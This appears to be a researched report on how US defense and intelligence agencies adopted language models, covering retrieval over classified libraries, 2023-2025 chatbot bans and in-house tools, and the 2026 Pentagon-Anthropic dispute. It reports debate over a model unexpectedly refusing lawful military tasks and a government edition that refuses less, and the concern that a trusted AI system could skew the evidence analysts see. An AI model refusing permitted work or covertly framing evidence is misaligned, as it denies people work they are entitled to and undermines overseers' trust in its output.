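The usual answer to Raymond's problem is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software supplies a model with documents for each question. The model is not trained on them. German illustrates RAG with the same Iraq analyst, who now wants the latest count of U.S. warships in the Persian Gulf.

Staff first have to prepare a library. They convert reports into clean text, split the text into passages, and attach each report's access label to its passages. Software then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the analyst types the question, a typical system works like this:

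1. Clearance check: the system identifies the analyst and looks up which reports the analyst may read.
2. Search: it turns the question into a vector and compares it with the passages from those reports only. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The system keeps the few passages that score highest.
3. Handover: it puts those passages into a prompt with the question and sends the prompt to a commercial model on secure servers. The model's weights stay fixed.
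4. Answer: the model writes an answer based on the passages, which the interface can display so that the analyst can check them.
5. Deletion: when the session ends, many secure systems erase the questions and answers.

The system has to check the analyst's clearance before it gives documents to the model. This check is an ordinary lookup that gives the same result every time, whereas instructing a model not to reveal something in its prompt works only some of the time. If the analyst asks about sources in Asia, the search finds nothing, and the model can't answer from secret material in its training because it wasn't trained on any. It may still answer from public material, so the interface should show where the answer came from.

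RAG also makes it easier to change who can see what. If the analyst moves to another desk, the agency updates an access list, and the system searches a different set of reports the next time the analyst asks a question. Because the reports are stored outside the model, a thief who copied the weights would get only a commercial model, without the agency's secrets.

Bhatt and colleagues would also check the permissions of everyone who will receive the answer. If the Iraq analyst asks for a draft email to a colleague, the system should use only passages that both of them may read, unless the analyst explicitly agrees to share more.

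### What retrieval leaves open

The clearance check depends on accurate access labels. If a label is too loose, a search can turn up in seconds a report that might otherwise have sat unread for years. An overly strict label leaves the analyst with an incomplete answer and no sign that anything is missing. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification. According to the memo behind it, outdated procedures caused "dysfunction" and were "endangering" the department's mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

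Correct labels still don't prevent aggregation, in which someone combines many harmless facts into a sensitive one. Fuel deliveries, canceled leave and a run of hotel bookings might each be unclassified but together reveal where a unit is going. A blog post from Canisius University argues that this is an inherent problem for the Pentagon's classification levels, because a model can combine several sources to infer things that no person had noticed.

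Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something sensitive, but someone has to spot the combination first. A set of 3,000 reports contains about 4.5 million possible pairs, so nobody can review them all in advance. Checking the analyst's clearance also doesn't help, because the analyst is cleared to read every report involved.

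Poor retrieval is a less dramatic but probably more common problem. The search might miss the newest count of warships because the report uses a code name, and return last month's count instead. The model would then write a fluent answer with the wrong number. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) raises a broader version of this concern, that a trusted system selects, ranks and frames the evidence before an analyst sees any of it.

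The concern is plausible. Graves cites Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, who said in April 2026 that AI "co-workers" would help draft key judgments within a couple of years. Graves wants agencies to record which systems influenced which reports, so they know which reports to reopen if a system proves unreliable. Graves also wants them to recheck models periodically, as they do cleared staff.

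That advice is hard to reconcile with deleting every session. David C recommends keeping enough records to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. But those records are also a target. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and Hassija, 2026) lists query logs, the search index and the prompts the system assembles among the places where a RAG system can expose sensitive information. An agency that deletes everything protects its analysts' questions but may be unable to investigate a leak. Keeping restricted logs for a limited period seems a reasonable compromise, though the logs would need the same protection as the reports.

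RAG also doesn't improve the underlying model. It can give today's ship count to a model that finished training a year ago, but it can't make that model better at reasoning about the count. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake because that model might not have "kept up with the frontier". Vincent (2026) reported the remark in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael's solution was to use models from several companies, but this helps only if the agency keeps updating them.

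### Training on secret data after all

Despite these risks, the Pentagon was reportedly discussing in March 2026 whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on its networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

Under the plan, an accredited data center would hold both a copy of the model and the secret data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to test the idea first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also covered the plan, but both outlets relied on an MIT Technology Review story that cited one defense official,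 so they don't corroborate each other.

An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, argues for such training. A commercial model doesn't know the military's secrets or vocabulary. The article proposes teaching it the vocabulary from unclassified material first, then training it on classified libraries inside an air-gapped system. Bhatt and colleagues agree that training embeds specialist knowledge in a model more effectively than RAG does, and note that it can lower the cost of each answer by allowing shorter prompts. For example, a trained model might recognize an obscure abbreviation in an intercepted message, while a RAG system would first have to find the right glossary.

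| | Retrieval (RAG) | Training on secret data |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secrets are | In a separate library | In the library and possibly in the weights |
| Who can safely use the model | Anyone cleared for the network, with a check on each question | Only people cleared for all the training data |
| Adding a report | Staff add it to the library | Engineers train the model again |
| Withdrawing a report | Staff delete it from the library | Engineers may have to retrain from an earlier version |
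| What a thief gets from the weights | A commercial model | Possibly secrets |
| Main advantage | Keeps compartments separate | Better grasp of specialist material |

The air gap in AFCEA's proposal keeps outsiders away from the trained model, but not insiders such as Raymond's Iraq analyst. The proposal therefore makes most sense for a group whose members are all allowed to read the same files, such as a single compartment. For an agency-wide model, RAG looks like the better choice, perhaps combined with training on unclassified military material.

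### British doubts about usefulness

An official deciding whether to accept these risks also has to consider how useful a model would be, and some senior British specialists expected little. In January 2024, *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (Adam C and Carter, 2024) compared a model that drafts reports to "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and substantial revision. Adam C was GCHQ's chief data scientist, and Carter worked at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. They thought models could help with proofreading, programming and searching large collections, but wanted models to give verifiable sources and take in new information quickly before becoming part of everyday intelligence work.

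Adam C was harsher at an event that April, according to The Stack, which relied on posts by Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor. Joshi quoted Adam C as calling the models "a really sketchy technology" for analysts, who have a profound obligation to be right. Adam C reportedly said that every apparent case of reasoning had turned out to be memorization, and doubted that people would still be discussing the technology in two to four years. The Stack contrasted his view with that of the CIA's Sheetal Patel, who wanted the United States to be the first country to use generative AI on its intelligence.

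Others in Britain were more hopeful. *AI and strategic decision making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study that GCHQ helped to commission, treated AI as a valuable tool for senior national security officials. *AI Spy*, a reply published on the defense commentary site Wavell Room, argued that models would do far more than process data and draft low-level reports, since they were starting to show some ability to read people.

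Adam C's claim about memorization has held up poorly. METR used new tasks for its November 2026 time horizons, so recalling old answers can't plausibly explain the models' results. The prediction that interest would fade was also wrong, as the CIA's plans for AI co-workers show.

The demand for verifiable sources has held up better. A RAG system can show an analyst the passages it retrieved, but the answer may not follow from them, so the analyst still has to read them.

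## What analysts and officers could use before 2026

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce in December 2025. In the three years between, officers and analysts worked under changing bans and warnings and used chatbots that their own agencies had built or bought. Secrecy only partly explains these limits, because most of the written restrictions applied to unclassified computers. U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, also had a language model on the classified network SIPRNet months before the Air Force launched one on the unclassified network NIPRNet.

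### Bans and guidance

The classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS had no connection to ChatGPT, so nobody had to ban it there. The 2023 orders concerned its use on unclassified government computers with web browsers and what staff might paste into it.

On September 6, 2023, the Navy's acting chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, wrote in a memo that commercial models such as ChatGPT "are not recommended for operational use cases" until the Navy had investigated and approved security controls for them. According to Federal News Network, Rathbun's reasons were that the models save every prompt, which could expose operations, and that they make things up, so people have to check their answers. The memo did not ban the models, and Rathbun promised access to language models through Jupiter, the Navy's own data platform. The memo seems to have stayed in effect for more than a year. The Marine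 Corps, which is part of the Department of the Navy, still cited it in October 2024, but *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued that December, lists it as superseded.

The Space Force went further on September 29, 2023, when its chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, told Guardians (its service members) in a memo to stop using government data in web-based AI tools. Such tools "are not authorized" on government systems without specific approval, according to the memo, quoted in Stars and Stripes (2023). Costa cited cybersecurity, data handling and procurement requirements. *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*, a Reuters story published by KSL, quoted another reason from the memo, "data aggregation risks".

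Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said the pause affected at least 500 Guardians who had been using the platform, which gives government staff access to several companies' models. Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, called the decision "very short-sighted".

Costa planned to issue new guidance within 30 days, but the clearest sign that the pause was easing came about nine months later, in June 2024, when the Air Force opened its chatbot NIPRGPT to Guardians. *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) describes that launch and a later contest for new uses of AI, but gives no formal end date for the pause.

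In October 2023, however, the Pentagon's leadership issued interim guidance that urged the services not to ban generative AI outright, but to document the risks of each use and justify the ones they accepted. The guidance was internal, but a spokesperson described it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. Staff could enter only information approved for public release into public tools, which ruled out classified and controlled unclassified information. An officer could therefore ask ChatGPT to shorten a published speech but not to tidy up a list of soldiers' medical appointments. The services could still set stricter rules, so the guidance did not overturn the Space Force's pause.

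The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), dated June 27, was similar. It discouraged commands from banning the tools, made users responsible for whatever they typed into public ones, and told them to "distrust and verify all outputs". The Marine Corps adopted much of the same wording in December. Because the guidance only discouraged bans, a cautious commander could still block a chatbot without breaking any rule.

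### Chatbots that agencies built or bought

The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 as an experiment, at no cost to users or their units. It could answer questions, draft letters and background papers, and write code. Places were limited at first, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024) warned Marines that they might be put on a waitlist.

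By July 2025 NIPRGPT had an authorization to operate and an IL5 rating, but the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) still forbade users to enter classified information, personally identifiable information, health records or export-controlled data. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Guardians used it to write performance reviews. They presumably left out names to comply with the rule on personal information.

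The Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, reached 80,000 users in its first three months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reported that some AI companies thought the Air Force was wasting time and money on its own system when it could have bought theirs. The Air Force scheduled NIPRGPT to close on December 31, 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened and months earlier than planned. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, users got no tool for exporting their chats and files.

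The Army's AI Integration Center built CamoGPT with a team of three service members and five contractors, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*. The team hosted models whose weights companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral had published, and trained none of its own. The chatbot could draw on Army doctrine and training materials (DefenseScoop, 2026). Aidan Doyle, an engineer on the team, said in WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*, "We're competing with 'control+F' in Adobe Acrobat." As of August 2025, CamoGPT had no internet access, so it couldn't look up recent events.

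After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Central Command's staff had far more meetings to summarize for far more people. The command's technology office tried to automate the summaries but failed because each recipient considered different things important. In early 2024 the command managed to put a language model called CENTGPT on SIPRNet, and programmers quickly adopted it, according to TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*. Until then, a programmer who needed to look something up had to use an unclassified computer, remember the answer and retype it on the secret one.

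Schuyler Moore, U.S. Central Command's chief technology officer, thought code was a good fit because a mistake shows up as soon as the program runs. By trying the model on their own work, the staff also learned to use it to find the relevant part of a long document, but not to expect a finished summary of several documents. The group was small, though. AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence* (2024) put it at a little over 500 people that October.

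Ask Sage was slower to handle sensitive data. In July 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the services could temporarily authorize it for unclassified information fit for public release, which excluded most office work. In May 2025 the Army launched an Enterprise LLM Workspace, built on Ask Sage, that could handle controlled unclassified information. In *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an announcement generated with the product, the U.S. Army promised versions for SIPRNet and higher networks by the end of that month. The CDAO soon paid another $10 million to extend the Workspace to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). By April 2026, German reported, 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribed to Ask Sage.

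By October 2023, the CIA had also developed a generative AI tool intended for wide use in the intelligence community. Stars and Stripes mentioned it in one sentence, without naming the model or the network. The State Department also had an internal chatbot.

| Tool | Model | Network | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Never disclosed; reportedly included Gemini and Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine | NIPRNet | Anyone with the Pentagon's standard identity card, including contractors |
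| CamoGPT | Llama 3.3 70B in early 2025, according to WIRED | NIPRNet and SIPRNet | Army staff, and Marines by October 2024 |
| CENTGPT | Not named; based on NIPRGPT, according to AFCEA | SIPRNet | Central Command staff |
| Army Workspace (Ask Sage) | More than 23 commercial models by January 2026, according to DefenseScoop | NIPRNet, with SIPRNet planned | Army staff, then joint commands |

Only CamoGPT allows a reasonable estimate of how far these tools lagged the public frontier. Its model, Llama 3.3 70B, was at most a few months old when WIRED wrote about it, since Meta had released it in December 2024. But it had never been a frontier model, and OpenAI's o1, which came out the same month, was much better at hard mathematics and programming. A soldier who judged AI by CamoGPT in early 2025 would have underestimated what the best models could do, even though CamoGPT's model was recent.

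Small models had the advantage of running on very little hardware. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, ran the same Llama model on four H100 chips in its Secure Compute Facility. CamoGPT's managers regarded the model as "expendable" and meant to replace it whenever a better one appeared. Users of Ask Sage were probably the least far behind, since it sold access to the commercial companies' own models, though only approved ones.

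### The Army blocks NIPRGPT

On March 7, 2025, the Center for Army Lessons Learned published *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), which recommended using the NIPRGPT chatbot to compare plans and analyze adversaries' social media. The Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks the following month.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, explained the block on NIPRGPT in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). He praised NIPRGPT for getting "hands on keyboard" but was not comfortable with its security, especially for personal information and sensitive contract data. He also stressed that the Army must still keep official records and answer freedom of information requests when it uses AI. The block covered at least one other early government chatbot.

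In the Air Force's defense, its rules already barred personal information from NIPRGPT. But a clerk could still paste in a roster, and the Army wanted a tool that could process such data lawfully. The Army was also about to launch its own Workspace, and blocking a free rival would have helped to move people over. The dispute was about whether a chatbot was safe for unclassified paperwork. The Army's own 2024 guidance had directed developers of AI tools to use accreditation reciprocity, but this did not oblige the Army to accept the Air Force's judgment.

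### How much classification explains

The fullest official account of what held the Pentagon back comes from Task Force Lima, which the deputy secretary of defense set up within the CDAO in August 2023 to study generative AI. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) found that units were only beginning to try generative AI and that their pilot projects were already struggling, especially when units tried to expand them.

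Even the most advanced pilot programs were short of computing power. The Pentagon's purchasing procedures suited hardware better than software that changes every few months, and its network approval process could not keep up with new security problems from AI. Many pilots depended on a leader who happened to have deep technical knowledge.

The task force wanted provisional authorizations for language models on the main cloud services, and licenses for frontier models. It also wanted NIPRGPT and CamoGPT to expand quickly, so that staff would have an alternative to commercial chatbots and be less likely to spill sensitive information into them. Its summary covers classification only briefly. On that subject, the task force mainly asked for research on aggregation and for the Pentagon to tell suppliers how much classified cloud computing it will need. The summary may understate the problem,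 because the CDAO cleared it for public release and could have left out difficulties on secret networks.

The timing of access also suggests that classification was not the main obstacle for most staff. If it had been, people on NIPRNet, which is unclassified, should have had frontier models soon after the public did. They had no department-wide portal until December 2025, although some could use Ask Sage earlier. When NIPRGPT launched, the laboratory's chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called it a "critical bridge" while larger commercial tools, which were not yet on the unclassified network, were "navigating our intense security parameters and other processes".

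Rules on unclassified data look like the most important cause there. They appear in nearly every order, and they were Garciga's main reason for blocking NIPRGPT. The General Services Administration, a civilian agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, does little classified work. Cooper (2023) reported on the trade site GovConWire that the agency still limited chatbots on its network in June 2023, three months before the Navy and Space Force memos, because they might leak government information.

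The evidence on procurement is less specific. Costa mentioned procurement, Task Force Lima complained about it, and DefenseScoop blamed acquisition and data ownership issues for the services' fragmented approaches, but none described a particular failed purchase.

There is clearer evidence that cost was a barrier. Chaillan said in 2023 that some Pentagon staff were paying Ask Sage's $30 monthly fee themselves to get help with reports. The Army Workspace was free for 30 days, after which a unit had to buy tokens from its own budget or lose access, just as it would if its commander banned the tool.

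The breadth of the Space Force's pause is the best evidence for plain caution. Federal News Network learned that the pause applied even when a Guardian gave a chatbot only public information. Costa's concern about aggregation could justify some of that breadth. But Seth Whitworth, a Space Force official, later recalled "a whole lot of unknowns" and a fear that data would leak, which sounds more like caution than a response to a known danger.

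Classification was a far greater barrier on the secret networks. An Army officer on NIPRNet could often use a public chatbot to ask about public information, but SIPRNet had no chatbot until someone installed one. CENTGPT and CamoGPT show that a determined team could do this by 2024, at least with modest models. Getting the best commercial models onto those networks was harder because it also required the companies' cooperation and their secure clouds.

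### Use at home

None of these records show how many officials used public models on their own phones and computers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, Chaillan warned that bans would push people to personal devices and said some had already created personal accounts on Ask Sage. But Chaillan had a product to sell and gave no count. Collen Roller, who created NIPRGPT, said in 2024 that people were no longer "throwing documents or information into ChatGPT", which implies that some had done so. Roller didn't say how many had, or how anyone could know they had stopped.

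The bans and pilots show what officials could use at work, but not how much they used chatbots privately. Officials who pasted work documents into a private account had good reason to keep quiet about it, and agencies would have had no record of permitted personal use, such as planning a holiday. An analyst with no chatbot on the office network may therefore still have had two years of practice at home.

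## Frontier models in classified and government clouds, 2024 to 2026

Companies began installing frontier models on secret networks while most Pentagon staff were still waiting for a chatbot on their unclassified computers. Press releases and news stories are the main record of these deployments, and a sentence such as "the Pentagon has ChatGPT" can refer to any of several stages. A company may have announced a service that nobody can use yet, or an official may have accredited it before anyone can log in. Once people can log in, only some will use it for real work. Months have sometimes passed between stages.

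| Service | Announced | Accredited | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's GPT-4 for intelligence agencies | May 7, 2024 | Not yet at launch | Live from May 2, 2024 | About 10,000 potential users at launch |
| Claude through Palantir | November 2024 | IL6, through Palantir | Late 2024 | Yes, until about October 2026 |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | December 2025 | IL5 | December 2025 | Yes, widely |
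| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | December 2025, as coming soon | IL5 | August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Eight companies' AI at IL6 and IL7 | May 1, 2026 | Unclear | No dates given | Models from four of the companies by October 2026, according to a contractor |

### Microsoft's GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies

In 2023 the CIA launched a service like ChatGPT, but only for unclassified work. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection, so that intelligence agencies could use it on top secret information. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) gives the details, drawn from an interview with William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions and technology.

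Microsoft called this GPT-4 deployment the first time a major language model had run fully cut off from the internet, though that depends on what counts as major. U.S. Central Command had put CENTGPT on SIPRNet a few months earlier, and hobbyists had been running Meta's published models on their own computers since 2023. But GPT-4 was much stronger than those models, and OpenAI had never published its weights.

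The work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Chappell said the team wasn't sure how to go about it when it started in 2022. Microsoft eventually installed GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release to the public until March 2023, after the project had begun. Much of the time presumably went into the servers and the network, which Microsoft could reuse for later models.

The installed model was static, so it could read files but not learn from them. Chappell told Manson that this would keep it from absorbing users' questions and later revealing them. But a static model also becomes outdated. The public had already been able to use GPT-4 for more than a year, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o, six days after Microsoft's announcement.

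Chappell said the service was "deployed", "live" and answering questions, but the intelligence agencies had yet to test and accredit it. The 18 months therefore covered only construction and did not include the wait for approval. The figure of 10,000 was the number of people who could in theory access the service, and anyone using it in its first week was probably testing it. The CIA and ODNI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the supplier's account was the only one.

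Microsoft announced in January 2025 that the intelligence community had authorized GPT-4o for top secret work in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-4o was then eight months old and no longer OpenAI's best model.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic reached secret networks by a shorter route. In November 2024, it announced with Palantir and Amazon's cloud division that intelligence and defense agencies could use its Claude models inside a Palantir environment. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. The environment ran on Amazon's cloud and already had an IL6 authorization, so Anthropic didn't need to build a secure data center and get it approved. Officials only had to consider an addition to a system they already knew.

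In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Claude sat "on top" of the military's existing software, appeared only in certain places, and worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It had no connection to weapons. An officer might, for example, ask for a summary of the week's reports on a port. Palantir's software would supply the reports, Claude would write the summary, and the officer would decide what to do about it. This was hands-on use with real secret files, but the officer would have seen little of what the model could do on its own.

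Claude was probably the first frontier model in regular use on the Pentagon's own classified networks. Scientific American's claim that it was the only large language model publicly known to be operating in the Pentagon's classified environment until early 2026 is too strong, because CENTGPT and CamoGPT were both on SIPRNet in 2024. Microsoft's GPT-4 is a weaker counterexample because it served the intelligence agencies.

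There is better evidence that people used Claude than that they used Microsoft's service. Some defense personnel came to prefer Claude Gov, Anthropic's government edition, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Scientific American. Staff used Claude to sort satellite images and drone footage, to help identify possible military targets, and for research, according to BBC reporting summarized in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Neither account gives the number of users.

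### Government editions and the awards of 2025

In 2025 the other large American developers also introduced government editions. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January, and xAI and Google followed in the summer with Grok for Government and Gemini for Government. These editions differ from the public products mainly in where they run and who can see the data, but the model's behavior can differ too. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June, it said the model refused less often when working with classified material. A public model might refuse to analyze a report on how a militia builds its bombs, although some analysts read such reports routinely. An official who had encountered such refusals at home could easily conclude that AI was useless for intelligence work.

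The Pentagon's CDAO awarded a contract to OpenAI in June 2025 and contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes the company's contract as a pilot program on how frontier AI could transform the Pentagon's operations. The awards show that the Pentagon wanted all four companies' technology, but they didn't give any analyst access to a model.

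### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini models. The Pentagon intended the portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, as Vincent reported.

ChatGPT opened on the portal on August 31, 2026, almost nine months after it was described as coming "soon." OpenAI had announced a custom version for the portal on February 9, 203 days before it opened. In June, the company expected it to open in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the approval followed months of security testing.

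This delay is significant because ChatGPT's case presented few difficulties. The network was unclassified, OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract since the previous June, and Hegseth had ordered staff in January to remove such obstacles. The testing may have found real problems, or OpenAI may have been slow to finish the product. Either way, the February announcement did not mean that officers had ChatGPT at work, and they still lacked it more than half a year later.

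OpenAI's announcement also described GenAI.mil as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", but that was roughly the number of people entitled to use it. It had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

Grok for Government arrived on GenAI.mil on the same day as ChatGPT. Starshield AI supplied it, using a model from xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. According to Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (2026), the Pentagon cleared both products for sensitive unclassified work and listed planning, logistics and administration among their uses.

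The Pentagon has also said it plans to bring frontier models to its wider workforce on SIPRNet, on JWICS and in special access programs. The August launch did not do this, because both products were approved only up to IL5. An analyst who wanted help with a secret report still needed a model inside a classified system such as Maven.

For most of 2026, the network someone worked on determined which company's model they knew. Staff on GenAI.mil had Gemini, while many people using AI on secret networks had Claude. Claude would have joined Gemini on the portal, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prevented it. Two officers could therefore disagree about what AI was good for because they had used different models.

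### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic ruled out using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can fire without a person approving each target. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". By mid-February 2026, after months of negotiations, officials were threatening to end the partnership, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

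On practical grounds, a senior administration official told Axios that the two categories had a large gray area, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon also objected in principle, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important tool, which in its view would endanger troops.

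Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and could endanger both American troops and civilians. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no say in operational decisions. Requiring surveillance to be lawful offered limited protection. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), existing law was not written with AI in mind, and the Pentagon can already collect large amounts of information about people, including their social media posts and concealed carry permits. AI makes this information much easier to use.

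The restriction on mass surveillance did leave a gray area. If an analyst searched purchased phone-location records for a foreign agent in Chicago, the records would also cover thousands of Americans, and the analyst might not know whether the search counted as mass surveillance until Claude refused to help. But the two sides could have defined the term more precisely. The restriction on autonomous weapons should have mattered even less to the people using Claude at the time, since, according to Kahn, the model wasn't connected to any weapon. The disagreement was mostly about future uses and who gets to set the limits. There may also have been some ill will, as a source told Axios that senior defense officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed a public fight.

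Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on February 27, and the Pentagon formally notified the company the following week. Amodei promised to challenge the label in court and argued that the law normally reserves it for foreign adversaries. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military about six months to phase out Claude. That is a long time to keep using a product deemed a national security risk, most likely because the Pentagon had no replacement ready. Amodei also wanted to avoid a sudden cutoff, saying it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations.

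### The agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon had already reached a deal with xAI to use Grok in classified systems, Axios reported on February 23. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. This weakens the claim that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier that set such limits, although OpenAI's may have been looser than Anthropic's.

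On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its secret and top secret networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later. For OpenAI and for SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, this was at least the second announcement of a classified deal.

Not all eight companies supplied a frontier model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the group included makers of proprietary models, open-source suppliers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The infrastructure companies can host other companies' models. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that Reflection had not publicly released any model (Warren (2026)).

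It is also unclear what the Pentagon had approved. Breaking Defense wrote that the companies' AI was now approved for IL6 and IL7 networks. But a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were still finalizing contract details, and the Pentagon did not say when any model would be available. The Pentagon had probably cleared the companies to proceed and approved particular systems later, since an authorizing official seems unlikely to have accepted the risk of a system whose supplier was still negotiating. On June 8 the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

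Warren, a critic of the policy, complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use", and asked for their full text. Most of the letter concerns surveillance and weapons, but Warren also asked how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a given job and what tests it runs to compare the models' accuracy. The answers matter because a choice of several models helps an analyst only if someone has found out which is best at, say, reading a damaged shipping document in Farsi. Warren noted that the Pentagon cited only how much staff were using AI as evidence that its adoption was succeeding.

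Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the contractor Palantir, gave the first clear public account of which models were in use. He said on CBS on October 11 that the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. People building AI applications could choose among them. Sankar's list covers four of the eight companies. It doesn't include Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, but they may have been hosting the models he named.

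### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, although a source close to Palantir had told Scientific American in March that it was "simple to swap out the models".

Reports even disagree about the deadline. 吳 gives the end of August. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by September 1. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), relaying a memo that Breaking Defense obtained, described that date as earlier than the Pentagon's. Under the memo, even a contractor that had never used a secret network had to search its systems for Anthropic's software.

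On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent). But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to 吳. Around October 12, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Claude. The day before, Sankar had said that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact.

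These accounts could all be true. The BBC's sources may have been describing the last 10%, outside Maven. If testing was still going on in June, Maven could have switched early in the summer, which by September was just about "months ago". But Michael did not explain what the 90% measured, which could have been users, systems or contracts, and the remaining 10% could have included the systems that people relied on most.

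None of the speakers was neutral. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had promised a quick exit, and Sankar's company sells the system that had to change models. The BBC's sources were anonymous. Still, an official's admission that 10% remained unfinished is more believable than a claim to have finished would have been, and the BBC's account is consistent with it. Most classified work had probably left Claude by early September, and nearly all of it by mid-October.

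The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

### What depending on one supplier meant for users

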